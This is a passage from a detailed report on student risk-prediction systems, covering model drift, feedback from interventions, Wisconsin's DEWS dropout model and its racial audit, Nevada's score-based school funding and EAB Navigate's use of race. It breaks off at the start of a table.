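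One study used the records of 1.3 million students who entered 23 US community colleges between 2010 and 2021 to predict who would return for a second year. Of four groups defined by sex and minority status, none consistently had the worst predictions. But the gap in AUC was larger where the groups differed more in how much the link between records and outcomes had changed. Differences in how much the records had changed had no clear effect on the gap. The evidence is weaker than the number of students suggests, because each college's results come from overlapping sets of training years and a single test year, 2021. The study also varied the age of the training data instead of following one model through successive cohorts.

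In *Is it Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) tested the same models on successive periods. Their data included two compulsory science and technology courses at an Australian university, with 1,427 and 1,246 students between 2015 and 2020. They trained models on the earliest years, tested them on the years just before the pandemic and on 2020, and compared students by citizenship. None of the seven fairness corrections they tried reliably kept the gaps between groups small.

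In one course, a corrected model's error rate was 6 points higher for the disadvantaged group than for the other group before the pandemic, but 7 points lower in 2020. The disadvantaged group's records had changed more in both periods, so the amount of drift did not predict which group would have the higher error rate. In the other course, the model with the widest gap in flag rates in early tests had the narrowest gap in 2020.

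Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because each course had only about 200 to 240 students a year. The researchers retrained each model 200 times on resampled data, but that does not account for chance differences in which students were in the test year.

Deho, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *When the Past != The Future* that unfairness rose in proportion to drift, and that changes in the records mattered more than changes in the outcome. This conflicts with their other paper and with the results from the community colleges.

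Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. In the earlier two-group example, group A had 100 high-risk students out of 1,000 and a false alarm rate of 5%. If enrolment changes so that 300 of the 1,000 are high-risk, the false alarm rate rises to 17%, although every score is still correct. Changes in who enrols can therefore widen or narrow a gap in error rates without making the model less reliable. Yao and colleagues measured only the AUC, so they would not have seen this effect directly.

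### What retraining repairs

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer records. This can correct the weights once a change has lasted long enough to appear in known outcomes. For eighth graders, that takes at least five years, while a model that predicts exam failure can get new outcomes twice a year.

At the Siberian university, retraining the background model slightly improved it in two of the semesters tested. Using all the earlier years or only the latest one made little difference, and the researchers chose the latest year to keep out old patterns. They removed the least stable items from the website models and limited their complexity, which helped somewhat more. The revised models did slightly better than the background model, so the website data still had some value.

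Adding older training data had different effects across the 23 community colleges. At some, each added year improved the AUC modestly, while at others it made no difference. At a third group, adding years improved accuracy at first, but including the oldest years reduced it. A college can find out which pattern applies by training models on several ranges of years and testing each one on its latest cohort.

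Training a model on only the latest year is also risky if that year was unusual. In the Belgian economics course, a model retrained on the lockdown year would have learned from a pass rate that lasted only one year.

### When past help changes the training data

Retraining is also harder when a school's help changes the outcomes. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that successful help makes a correct warning look wrong. Changing the outcome is the purpose of the system, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, but it still complicates training and testing.

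Suppose 60 of every 100 students with a certain record drop out if nobody helps them, and 30 do if they get tutoring. A school tutors everyone whose estimated risk is above 50%. The first model estimates 60%, so these students get tutoring and 30 drop out. The school retrains the model on that result. The new model estimates 30%, so students with the same record in the next cohort get no tutoring and 60 drop out. After another round of retraining, the estimate returns to 60% and the school tutors such students again.

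*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows that estimates settle under repeated retraining if, roughly, the outcome responds smoothly and not too strongly to the prediction. If a school gave more tutoring at higher estimated risks, so that the dropout rate was 60% minus half the estimate, successive estimates would be 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5%, and would settle at 40%. That estimate is accurate as long as the tutoring continues, but the school can't learn from it that 60% would drop out without tutoring.

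Feedback can also reinforce a prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes self-fulfilling loops, in which decisions based on a model make its predictions come true. If a flag led a teacher to expect less of a student, and the student then did worse, the new data would appear to confirm the flag. Some researchers fear that retraining will amplify such effects. But *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that repeated retraining finds the factors in outcomes that do not depend on the model, even when they are weak, provided that successive predictions are linearly related. This condition holds in the example where help increases gradually with risk, but not in the one where tutoring starts at 50%.

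Feedback could widen gaps between groups as well. Suppose tutoring takes place after school and students who depend on the bus cannot stay. Students who live nearby improve, and the retrained model lowers their estimated risk. If bus use can be inferred from the records, bus riders move to the top of the list for tutoring they cannot attend, while nearby students lose the help that was working.

There is little evidence on how often any of this happens in schools. Adeyemi (2025), in *Designing a Feedback-Driven Decision Support System for Dynamic Student Intervention*, retrained a model on students' results after they had received help. The model's typical error fell by 10.7%, and its predicted scores for the helped students rose. Adeyemi presents this as an improvement, but a model trained on results that students achieved with help may underestimate how much similar students need it. *Statistical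 Inference under Performativity* (2026) repeatedly retrains a model on education data, but a simulator generates the students' results.

Helping flagged students also distorts the measured miss rate. If 100 students would fail without help and the school flags 80 of them, the miss rate is 20%. If help then keeps 40 of the 80 from failing, only 60 students fail, and 20 of those had no flag. The miss rate is now 33%, although the same students were flagged. Staff in Siberia were already using the traffic lights, so some of the rise in the miss rate there may be due to help that worked.

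Schools can reduce these problems by recording who received help and what kind. The record is less useful if every high-risk student got help, because the training data then includes no similar students who went without it. Training only on records from before the system began avoids the feedback, but those records become a year older with every new cohort.

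## Wisconsin's statewide dropout predictions, 2012 to 2023

Between 2012 and 2023, Wisconsin used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to estimate how likely each public school student in the middle grades was to graduate from high school on time. DEWS is probably the best documented early-warning model in everyday use, because researchers obtained several years of its predictions and the students' outcomes, and journalists obtained an internal audit of its errors by race.

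### Why the state built it

About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate within four years, one of the highest rates in the United States, but the state's gaps between student groups are among the largest. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI), the state's education agency, launched DEWS in 2012 as part of an effort to close them. According to American Institutes for Research's *Making Connections* (2015), the state aimed to halve the graduation gaps by race and family income by 2017. In 2019–20, more than 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students.

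The model used only data that districts already had to report. It made predictions for more than 225,000 students, according to *Of Needles and Haystacks*. Schools got the predictions at practically no cost. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) describes this as the state's main way of getting schools to use them. Knowles had built the system.

### From school records to a label

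DPI scored students at the start of grades 6 to 9, using their records from the previous year. A new ninth grader's score, for example, came from a model of eighth graders. High school counsellors, the main users, relied on that model to decide which incoming students to see first.

According to Perdomo and colleagues, the model used attendance, state test scores, suspensions, changes of school, and whether the student had repeated a grade. It also took into account whether a disciplinary incident involved assault, drugs or a weapon. Other inputs were sex, disability, English proficiency, eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunch, and race, in seven categories. The model also used data about the student's classmates, such as their average test scores and the share who were not White. Two students with the same attendance, marks and conduct could therefore get different scores from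 the model because of their own race or their classmates' race.

Wisconsin DPI's online guide to the scores, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, lists attendance, discipline, moves and test results, but covers race only with the phrase "a combination of student demographic attributes". School staff would not have learned from it that the model used race. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a former Milwaukee student said she was shocked to learn this.

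The software could try about 30 prediction methods on the state's data. According to Wisconsin DPI's documentation, it ranked them by AUC divided by the square root of running time, so a method with an AUC of 0.80 that ran in one minute would rank above a method with an AUC of 0.88 that took two. It also picked a second set of methods that were as different from one another as possible, and combined the methods in each set into ensembles.

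DPI trained new models every year, one for each grade, on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knew. For 2020–21, it trained the eighth-grade model on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so the training records were five to nine years old. The newest records for the fifth-grade model would have been about eight years old.

Annual retraining protects against drift only if the input data mean the same thing each year. Wisconsin's test scores did not, because the state used three different tests over these years. When DPI added results from the third test to its preliminary dropout-risk scores for 2016–17, the margins of error grew and DPI labeled more students as moderate risk. In spring 2020 the state cancelled its tests because of the pandemic, and DPI substituted scores from the year before. An eighth grader's prediction for 2020–21 therefore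 depended on a test taken in sixth grade.

The result was a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the student's percentage chance of graduating on time, and a margin of error. Together they determined the label:

- High risk: score + margin < 78.5
- Low risk: score − margin > 78.5
- Moderate risk: everything in between

DPI chose a threshold of 78.5 to balance the number of students in each category, but schools could set a different one. The margin was about 3 points for most students, so those who scored below 75.5 counted as high risk and those who scored above 81.5 counted as low risk. A student with a score of 74 would count as high risk if the margin was 3 but moderate risk if it was 5. Because the margin hardly varied, counsellors could learn little from it about which predictions were the least certain.

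Staff could also see separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, moves and test results, which were meant to show where a student might need help. Ines, who missed 25 days, would have had a high-risk rating for attendance, since the cutoff was 20 days.

The system flagged students by labeling them high risk. DPI advised schools to act first for these students, then look at those labeled moderate risk.

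### How often the labels were right

Perdomo and colleagues studied the roughly 215,000 students who were in eighth grade between 2013–14 and 2016–17. The first two columns below give their figures, rounded, and the last two give the number of students per 1,000 that these figures imply.

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time | Graduates per 1,000 students | Non-graduates per 1,000 students |
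|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | 70% | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 83% | 97% | 805 | 25 |

The labels clearly separate students by risk. But about 70% of the flags were for students who graduated, and about half of the students who did not graduate had no flag. More than a third of them had a low-risk label. In another guide, Wisconsin DPI compared a flag to a car's "check engine" light and warned that not all flagged students drop out. Some flagged students may have graduated because a school helped them.

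The scores were misleading. DPI told schools that a score of 60 meant 60% of similar students in earlier cohorts had graduated on time. In the later cohorts, about 80% of non-White students with that score graduated, and an even higher share of White students did. Perdomo and colleagues call this error benign because students with higher scores still graduated more often. But it matters because DEWS applied a fixed threshold of 78.5 and a teacher might take a score literally.

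The cause may have been how DPI trained the models. Its software had an option to repeat the records of non-graduates, the rarer outcome, so that they made up more of the training data. This tends to make a model overstate risk, as in the Ontario replica. The documentation does not establish that DPI used the option for the scores it released. When Perdomo and colleagues trained new models on Wisconsin's records, the estimates were well calibrated, so the records were probably not the cause.

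### What the 2021 audit measured

In 2021, DPI examined the system's errors by race. The news organisation The Markup obtained the results and reported in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for White students. The published findings did not include the rates for each group.

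The Markup's wording doesn't make clear which rate DPI compared. It could be the share of graduates who had been flagged, which this report calls the false alarm rate, or the share of flags that were wrong. Other data on the system make it possible to test each reading.

Based on the table above, about 8% of all graduates were flagged. The first row below shows the rates that would produce both this average and the reported gaps if Black students made up about 7% of graduates, Hispanic students made up about 11%, and everyone else had the same rate as White students. The second row uses an average of 70%, the share of all flags that were wrong, and assumes that half of the flagged students were Black and a fifth were Hispanic.

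| What DPI may have compared | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates who had a flag | 3% | 21% | 45% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 45% | 63% | 87% |

The second row is not believable. It would mean that 87% of flagged Black students graduated, compared with only 75% of all Black students, so the system would have been flagging those who were more likely to graduate. It also conflicts with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that White students graduated more often than other students with the same score. The first row has neither problem, so DPI almost certainly compared the share of graduates who had been flagged. The rates in the table are rough, since DPI may have used other years or counted moderate-risk labels as flags.

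If the first row is about right, almost half of the Black students who graduated had entered high school with a high-risk label, compared with about one in 30 of the White students who graduated. If 65% of flagged Black students and 70% of flagged White students graduated, Chouldechova's formula gives the share of non-graduates the system failed to flag as about 27% for Black students and 80% for White students.

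### Why the ranking favoured White students

Perdomo and colleagues compared students who had the same chance of graduating. Among those with an 80% chance, White students had scores of about 35 and other students had scores of about 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the White students first. Students with disabilities and students from low-income families also had higher scores than equally at-risk students outside those groups.

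The model exaggerated everyone's risk, but it exaggerated White students' risk the most, so in one sense it was more accurate for the students it disadvantaged. If a student has an 80% chance of graduating, a score of 60 is wrong by 20 points and a score of 35 is wrong by 45.

This is compatible with the 42-point gap in false alarm rates, which results largely from Black students' lower graduation rate, as in the earlier example of two groups with one threshold. Among students who were doing well, Black students were more likely than White students to be flagged unnecessarily. A struggling Black student could still have been called later than a White classmate at the same risk.

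Recalibrating the scores would have reduced both problems. A White student with a score of 35 and another student with a score of 60 would both have moved up to 80. DPI would then have ranked them equally and flagged neither. It would have flagged far fewer than 11% of students unless it also raised the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues recommend training methods that check and correct calibration in many subgroups.

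The evidence on ranking combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American students into one group, so it does not show how large the error was for Black students alone. It also compares students across the whole state, whereas a counsellor ranks students within one school. Because Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, much of the difference could lie between schools, and the ranking within a typical school might be more or less fair than the statewide figures suggest. Testing this would require calibration results for individual schools.

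### What schools did with the scores

DPI recommended that schools use the labels but could not require them to. Between 2018 and 2021, about two-thirds of districts logged on to see their scores at least once a year. Larger districts did so more often, probably because teachers in small rural districts already know their students. Perdomo and colleagues also report more use in districts with lower graduation rates and more poverty, but these links were weak. How regularly a district logged on had a correlation of −0.16 with its graduation rate and almost zero with household income.

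A study of Wisconsin middle school principals, which Clune and Knowles describe, found that the predictions were less closely tied to help for students than they could have been. Schools needed time for staff to meet, people to provide the support, and a way to check whether it worked. The state supplied a list of names, a guide and some training sessions. Schools' own lists of at-risk students often differed from the state's, and many schools knew this, so the state's list did not necessarily determine which students got attention.

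García Mathewson writes in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that educators lacked proper training in interpreting the labels and responding to them. If so, even an accurate label might have changed very little for a student.

### Whether a high-risk label raised graduation

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to test whether the flags helped students graduate. A student whose score plus margin was 78.4 was labeled high risk, and one at 78.6 moderate risk. These students are so similar that any sudden difference in graduation rates at 78.5 should come from the label. Comparing all flagged students with all unflagged students could not show whether the flags helped, because the flagged students were at higher risk to begin with.

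The researchers took the students within one point of the threshold and fitted this equation:

graduation = α + τH + γd + βdH

H is 1 for students with a high-risk label and 0 otherwise, and d is the score's distance from the threshold of 78.5. The terms with d let graduation rise or fall gradually with the score, at a different rate on each side of the threshold. The remaining jump at the threshold, τ, is the estimated effect of the label.

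The method fails if someone can push students over the threshold, or if the students on each side differ in some other way. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign of either. Scores did not bunch on one side, and students just above and below the threshold were similar in attendance, race and family income.

| Comparison | Students | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
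| High instead of moderate risk, within 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| The same, within half a point | 952 | +5.7 points | −4 to 15.5 |
| The same, within 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Moderate instead of low risk, within 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm. Perdomo and colleagues also give a 75% interval of 0.8 to 8.7 points, which excludes zero. That is a weak standard, because a 75% interval would exclude zero in a quarter of the cases where there was no effect.

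The main estimate depends on the range of scores included, and doubling that range cut the estimated gain in half. Perdomo and colleagues say their conclusions hold regardless of the range, and every interval does include zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points, they would need about four times as many students near the threshold. That means about 16 cohorts instead of four, more than DEWS ever scored.

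The estimated effect of a high-risk label on graduation was 1.8 points for students who were not White, 2.8 points for students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, and −0.1 points for girls, all below the overall estimate. Each of these estimates has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points either way, so the differences may well be due to chance. If the estimates were exact, the labels would have widened the racial graduation gap among students near the threshold. By rough arithmetic, the effect for White students would have to be about 9 points to produce the overall figure.

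The comparison is also limited to students near the threshold, most of whom would have graduated anyway. It does not measure effects on students with much lower scores, who may have received more help. If a school gave the same attention to students labeled moderate-risk and high-risk, graduation rates would not jump at the threshold even if the attention worked.

Perdomo and colleagues used only districts that logged on every year, to try to exclude schools that ignored the system. But their login data begin in 2018, and the students in the study had entered high school between 2014 and 2017, so the data do not show whether counsellors saw these students' labels when the students arrived.

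The researchers also tested whether adding a student's label and score to all the student's records improved predictions of graduation, as it should if the labels changed outcomes. The AUC was 0.863 with the label and score and 0.862 without them. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems, because the score is calculated from the same records. Only the yearly changes in the model could separate the effect of the score from the effect of the records.

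Press reports were more negative than the revised paper. García Mathewson, describing research that The Markup had cited in April 2023, wrote that the researchers expected higher graduation rates among students labeled high-risk but "didn't find that". She added that they could not rule out an effect of zero. The September 2023 revision reports a graduation rate 4.8 points higher among those students but notes that the difference may be due to chance. Perdomo and colleagues kept that conclusion when they published the study at a conference in June 2025. The evidence shows only that any benefit was too small or too uneven to detect with four cohorts, not that the labels failed.

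### The state's reply and the 2023 pause

DPI defended the system when The Markup published its investigation. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that the analysis was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". She said that DPI needed tools like DEWS because the education system was systemically racist. After further questions, Swetz replied that The Markup fundamentally misunderstood how the system worked, but she did not explain what it had misunderstood. DPI told PBS Wisconsin, a public broadcaster, that it used the past to predict the future so that it could change that future by directing support to students who might need it.

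This is a fair answer to the claim that the gap in false alarm rates proves bias, since much of the gap follows from unequal graduation rates. It does not address the ranking, in which the same score meant different things for White students and others. It also depends on the labels having led to support, which DPI had not shown.

In September 2023, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, used Wisconsin as an example in a report on civil rights in schools. Its lead author, Kristin Woelfel, told García Mathewson that under US civil rights law a government's use of race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout might be a compelling interest, but using race would be hard to justify if the labels did not keep students from dropping out. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union saw a possible violation if the labels stigmatised students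 without demonstrably helping them. No court appears to have ruled on the question. DPI told García Mathewson that it was studying its early-warning systems and considering changes.

A few weeks later, DPI paused DEWS and a second system that predicted readiness for college and careers. Districts lost access to both sets of scores on 12 October 2023. DPI wrote to district administrators that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of schools and students. The letter did not mention race, The Markup or the research on graduation, so the reason for the pause is uncertain. DPI told districts to keep using local data to prevent dropout, but such data can have the same problems, and nobody has audited each district's methods.

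The pause notice was still on DPI's website in August 2026, and the department does not seem to have announced a replacement.

### Scoring schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have directed help just as well without scoring individual students. They trained one model on information about each student and the student's school and district, and another on the school and district information alone. Both models also used census and school finance data, such as local household income and spending per pupil. They trained the models on about 160,000 students and tested them on about 40,000 others. They compared the 11% of students each model rated riskiest, the same share that DEWS flagged.

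| The riskiest 11% according to | Individual and school data | School data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

School data predict dropout so well because Wisconsin's schools are so unequal. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the students who leave without a diploma. Their graduation rates are close to 70%, about the same as for the students DEWS flagged. More than two-thirds of their students are Black or Hispanic, and more than 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch.

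Perdomo and colleagues report that adding individual records raised the AUC by 0.08, or 10%, so the school-level model must have had an AUC of about 0.80. DEWS also had an AUC of 0.80 in use, although its inputs included each student's attendance, test scores and discipline record. The comparison somewhat favours the school-level model, because the researchers trained and tested it on students from the same years, while DEWS predicted outcomes for later cohorts than those it was trained on.

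The two methods overlook different students. A school-level model gives everyone at a school nearly the same score, so it misses struggling students at successful schools. About 10% of the test students were outside the school-level model's highest-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues respond that these students attend schools with more resources and fewer at-risk classmates, where staff are more likely to have time for them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

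The individual model tends to miss students with better attendance and test scores at schools with low graduation rates. It also selects many more boys. Students in the school-level group are closer to meeting graduation requirements, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that these students might respond better to help.

School-level targeting avoids labeling individual students, and the state can use it for measures that apply to a whole school, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Venzke supports using school-level data on privacy and civil rights grounds. But this approach would not necessarily remove race from the decision, because the school-level model included the share of a student's classmates who were not White and the racial composition of the district.

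### When individual prediction is worth having

The claim that both methods work equally well depends on how help affects students. Perdomo and colleagues assume that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same amount, for example 5 percentage points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. A Wisconsin cohort has about 65,000 students, so the riskiest 11% are about 7,150 students. A gain of 5 points would produce about 360 more graduates with either method.

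Suppose instead that help prevents one in eight failures to graduate. The individual model's group contains about 2,790 students who would not graduate without help, and the school-level group contains about 2,290. Help would produce about 350 more graduates in the first group and 285 in the second, making individual prediction 22% more effective.

Under this second assumption, the value of individual prediction also depends on its cost. If the state has a budget B for both prediction and help, and prediction costs C, individual scores produce more graduates when

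(B − C) × 0.39 > B × 0.32

The two numbers are the shares of students in each group who do not graduate. The condition holds as long as prediction costs less than about 18% of the budget. Wisconsin already collected the records, so prediction would probably have cost much less than that. If help raises every student's chance of graduating equally, individual prediction is not worth paying for. No trial in Wisconsin tested which assumption is closer to the truth, and the estimates near the threshold are much too imprecise to show which one is.

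*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) examines the same choice more generally, using a theoretical model of people who belong to larger units, such as schools or neighbourhoods. In this model, individual predictions do better than unit averages only when inequality between units is low and the budget for help is large.

Both conditions make sense for schools. If every school in a state had a graduation rate of 90%, choosing students by school average would be no better than choosing them at random, and the state would need individual records to identify who was at risk. If most of the students at risk attended a few schools, a state with a small budget could spend all of it there. With a larger budget, it would also have to find the struggling students at schools where most do well, and school averages would be little help.

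Wisconsin is close to the case of high inequality and a small budget. Perdomo and colleagues think their result might also hold in similar Midwestern states, such as Minnesota or Illinois, but they caution against applying it to places as different as New York City without further research.

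## Risk scores in Nevada school funding and university advising

Wisconsin built its own model and published documentation that helped outsiders work out how the model treated different students. Many schools and colleges buy a model instead, and the seller usually keeps the formula secret. Public records and reporting have still revealed a good deal about two commercial products in the United States. Nevada uses a score from the software company Infinite Campus to divide school funding, and the company EAB sells universities advising software called Navigate.

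### How Nevada came to fund schools by risk score

In 2019 Nevada replaced its 1967 school funding formula. The new formula gives schools a base amount for every student and extra money for English learners, gifted students and students "at risk". At first, students counted as at risk if they were eligible for free or reduced-price lunch. That was a poor measure of poverty, because a federal rule lets a school with enough low-income students serve free meals to everyone, and Nevada then counted the whole school. The Nevada Commission on School Funding's *At-Risk Definition History* (2024) puts the number of at-risk students at 271,618 in 2021, more than half of the state's students.

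A 2023 Nevada law redefined at-risk students as the 20% of students who most need help to graduate. The state identifies them using a score from the company Infinite Campus, which already calculated it for schools as an early warning. Lieberman (2024), in *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding*, reports that the model draws on 150 million student-years of records and weighs 75 factors, including test scores, behaviour incidents, household size and how often parents log in to check grades. Scores run from 50 to 150, and a low score means a high risk of not graduating.

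On 1 October each year, the state flags every student whose score is in the lowest fifth, which in the first year meant 72 or less. The school receives an extra 35% of the base amount for each flagged student the following year. Schools receive other funding instead for English learners and students in special education, so at-risk funding covered only about 13% of Nevada's students in 2023–24.

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* reports that the number of eligible students fell from over 240,000 to about 63,000, while funding per student rose from about $300 to almost $3,000. The Commission on School Funding, which advises the state on the formula, gives exact figures.

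| | 2021–22, low-income count | 2023–24, risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible students | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Money per eligible student | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

The risk score explains only part of the thirteenfold rise in funding per student, because total funding also more than tripled. If the state had divided the larger total among the earlier number of students, funding would have been about $800 per student.

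State officials argue that small sums spread widely achieve little. Megan Peterson, the deputy superintendent in charge of school funding, told Lieberman that a school cannot provide any service with $200 a student. The low-income count was about to become even less useful, because the federal threshold for free meals had dropped and preliminary figures suggested that more than 78% of students would soon be eligible.

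### Which students and districts gained

Using the average amounts in the table, a school received more at-risk money if it kept more than about 8% of its old at-risk count. Statewide, about a quarter of the count remained, so many schools probably gained, but others lost heavily. At Mater Academy, a group of three charter schools, the number of at-risk students fell from about 1,700 to 45. That would have cut its at-risk money from roughly $410,000 to $140,000, though it receives a separate and larger amount for its English learners. Another charter leader told the Commission that only three of his 800 students qualified and that all three had already graduated.

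*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state by the research organisation WestEd, compared flagged students with the rest in 2023–24. The score flagged 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of White students and 4% of Asian students. It also flagged 24% of boys, 17% of girls and more than half of the children in foster care.

The change seems to have shifted the at-risk count toward Black students, who make up 12% of Nevada's students and 28% of those the score flags. Under the old definition, almost 60% of all students counted as at risk in 2022–23, so even if every Black student had been included, they would have made up only about a fifth of the count. The 28% includes some English learners and students with disabilities, who do not bring in at-risk money, so the shift in funding may be somewhat different.

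Tanner and colleagues also compared the score with direct certification, a narrower measure of poverty. It counts children who automatically qualify for free meals because their family receives public benefits, such as food assistance. The last column below is a rough estimate based on their published changes and percentages.

| | Share of at-risk students under the score, 2022–23 | Share under direct certification |
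|---|---|---|
| Clark County (Las Vegas) | 85% | about two-thirds |
| Washoe County (Reno) | 8% | about 11% |
| State-authorised charter schools | 3% | about 9% |

Clark County's students may be less likely to graduate than equally poor students elsewhere. But some principals said in an evaluation of the formula that they did not know what the 75 factors were, so they may not have entered all the relevant information. If some districts keep more complete records than others, record-keeping will account for some of the differences in funding. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

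### Objections to the score

#### Low-income students without a flag

New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) objects that hundreds of thousands of low-income students no longer bring in extra money, although research shows that they cost more to educate well. While 96% of flagged students are eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, most poor students are not flagged. Only 36% of directly certified students are, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025).

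The score also leaves many students who are behind in class unflagged. It flagged 39% of those at the lowest level on the state English test. This does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, because the score was built to predict graduation rather than how much help a student needs.

Another problem is that the state would still flag a fifth of students if graduation rates improved everywhere or a pandemic doubled the number in trouble. It also provides over $3,000 for a student at the threshold but nothing for one just above it. New America proposes a sliding scale instead, with some money for every low-income student and more for those at higher risk.

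#### Support that ends when a student improves

Of the 63,047 students who were funded as at-risk in the 2022–23 count, only 53% were funded that way in the next count. About 17% had left Nevada's public schools, and 3% had moved into another funding category. The remaining 27%, or 16,984 students, no longer had a score low enough to qualify. Under direct certification, only 12% would have lost eligibility because their own status changed.

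Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group that wants the state to use direct certification, calls this "punishing success" in *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*. Some of the 16,984 students may have improved because of the extra support. Others probably had one bad year and recovered without it. Because the threshold is relative, a student can also cross it when other students' scores fall. Tanner and colleagues did not test which of these happened. The school receives the money a year late, so a student who improves still brings in funding for one more year.

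The turnover affects a district most when gains and losses do not cancel out. Clark County's count fell by only 49 students between the two years, but Washoe County's fell by 1,833, or 36%. About half of Washoe's drop came from changed scores and the rest from students moving or changing category. The Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that a district representative told lawmakers the district's at-risk money fell from $15 million to $10 million. Small districts had the largest swings, from a 43% fall in Douglas County to a 63% rise in Lincoln County, which started with 43 students. Educate Nevada Now says that Clark County lost $36 million in 2025–26, about what 11,000 students bring in.

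#### Secret weights

Infinite Campus has published its list of factors but not their weights. Districts can see each student's score, but a principal cannot tell which problem lowered it or what help might raise it. Educate Nevada Now (2024) testified to the Commission that a principal had found two students whose records were identical except for gender, and that the boy qualified but the girl did not.

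When the company confirmed to Lieberman in February 2024 that the model used race and gender, it was considering removing both. By early 2025 it had done so, according to the Great Basin Sun. WestEd's figures by race and gender come from scores calculated before that change, so they describe an older version of the model. When WestEd presented those figures in November 2025, commission members were still discussing the legal and ethical problems of using gender. Nobody seems to have published flag rates for the revised model.

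The company has told Nevada that its predictions are about 95% accurate, but that figure is hard to interpret. About 19% of Nevada's students do not graduate on time, so predicting that everyone will graduate would be right 81% of the time. If the 95% applied to the state's rule of flagging the lowest-scoring fifth of students, only about 15% of flags would be wrong, and the model would miss about one in ten of the students who do not graduate on time. That would be extraordinary for a system that also scores young children. In Wisconsin, by comparison, about 70% of the flags on new ninth graders were for students who went on to graduate. The company may have measured accuracy on students close to graduation, or in some other way.

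Ryan Watkins, a professor of educational technology, reviewed a 2019 company paper for Lieberman and found the method largely sound. He was judging the design, so his review does not show how often the flags are right for Nevada's Black students or its girls. Tanner and colleagues did not test this either. They call the score better targeted than a count of poor students, but they state that they are assuming it predicts graduation accurately.

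### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

The Commission voted in March 2024 to drop the fixed limit of one fifth of students and let the State Board of Education decide, for each two-year budget, how many students qualify. The legislature kept the limit. According to the minutes of the Nevada State Board of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025), Amanda Morgan of Educate Nevada Now, who helped draft the 2025 education bill, said that an early version had removed the limit, but it was kept because the budget had already set the amount per student and adding students would have diluted that amount.

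The State Board's subcommittee spent the second half of 2025 looking for a simpler definition based on family benefits and test scores. According to the Nevada State Board of Education minutes for August, the subcommittee's first models identified only 10% to 20% of about 120,000 directly certified students. That is far fewer students than the risk score flags. In October the subcommittee asked for versions covering about a fifth of all students, but it did not settle on a definition.

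In November 2025 the Commission asked its consultants for ways to smooth the yearly swings and for a short, public index nearly as accurate as the score. A scan of other states, presented to the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) in December, found that most define at-risk students mainly by family poverty.

In 2026 the Nevada Commission on School Funding backed two changes to how the money reaches schools. In February it supported letting a student qualify for more than one kind of extra funding if the state finds new money, with special education kept separate. Its *Minutes Summary* (2026) puts the full cost at about $200 million. In April it voted to count students on a single day in the current year, which would end the one-year lag, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). At that point its at-risk group was still waiting for data on what the money had achieved.

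By May, the Nevada Commission on School Funding had four possible topics for the only bill it may request for the 2027 session, and one was ending the fixed fifth (*Bill Draft Request*, 2026). In November, Hernandez reported that officials were proposing changes to steady funding for districts with falling enrolment (*What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*, 2026). Neither body appears to have adopted a replacement for the score.

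### Race in EAB's Navigate

Navigate gives university advisers a risk rating for each student, based on a model fitted to that university's past students. In March 2021 The Markup published an investigation by Todd Feathers, who had used public records requests to get documents about the models from public universities. The models at four large universities (Texas A&M, Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Houston) used race as a predictor, and some of the documents described it as a "high impact predictor".

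For three of the universities, The Markup could compare how often the models rated students as high risk.

| University | Black women compared with White women | Black men compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
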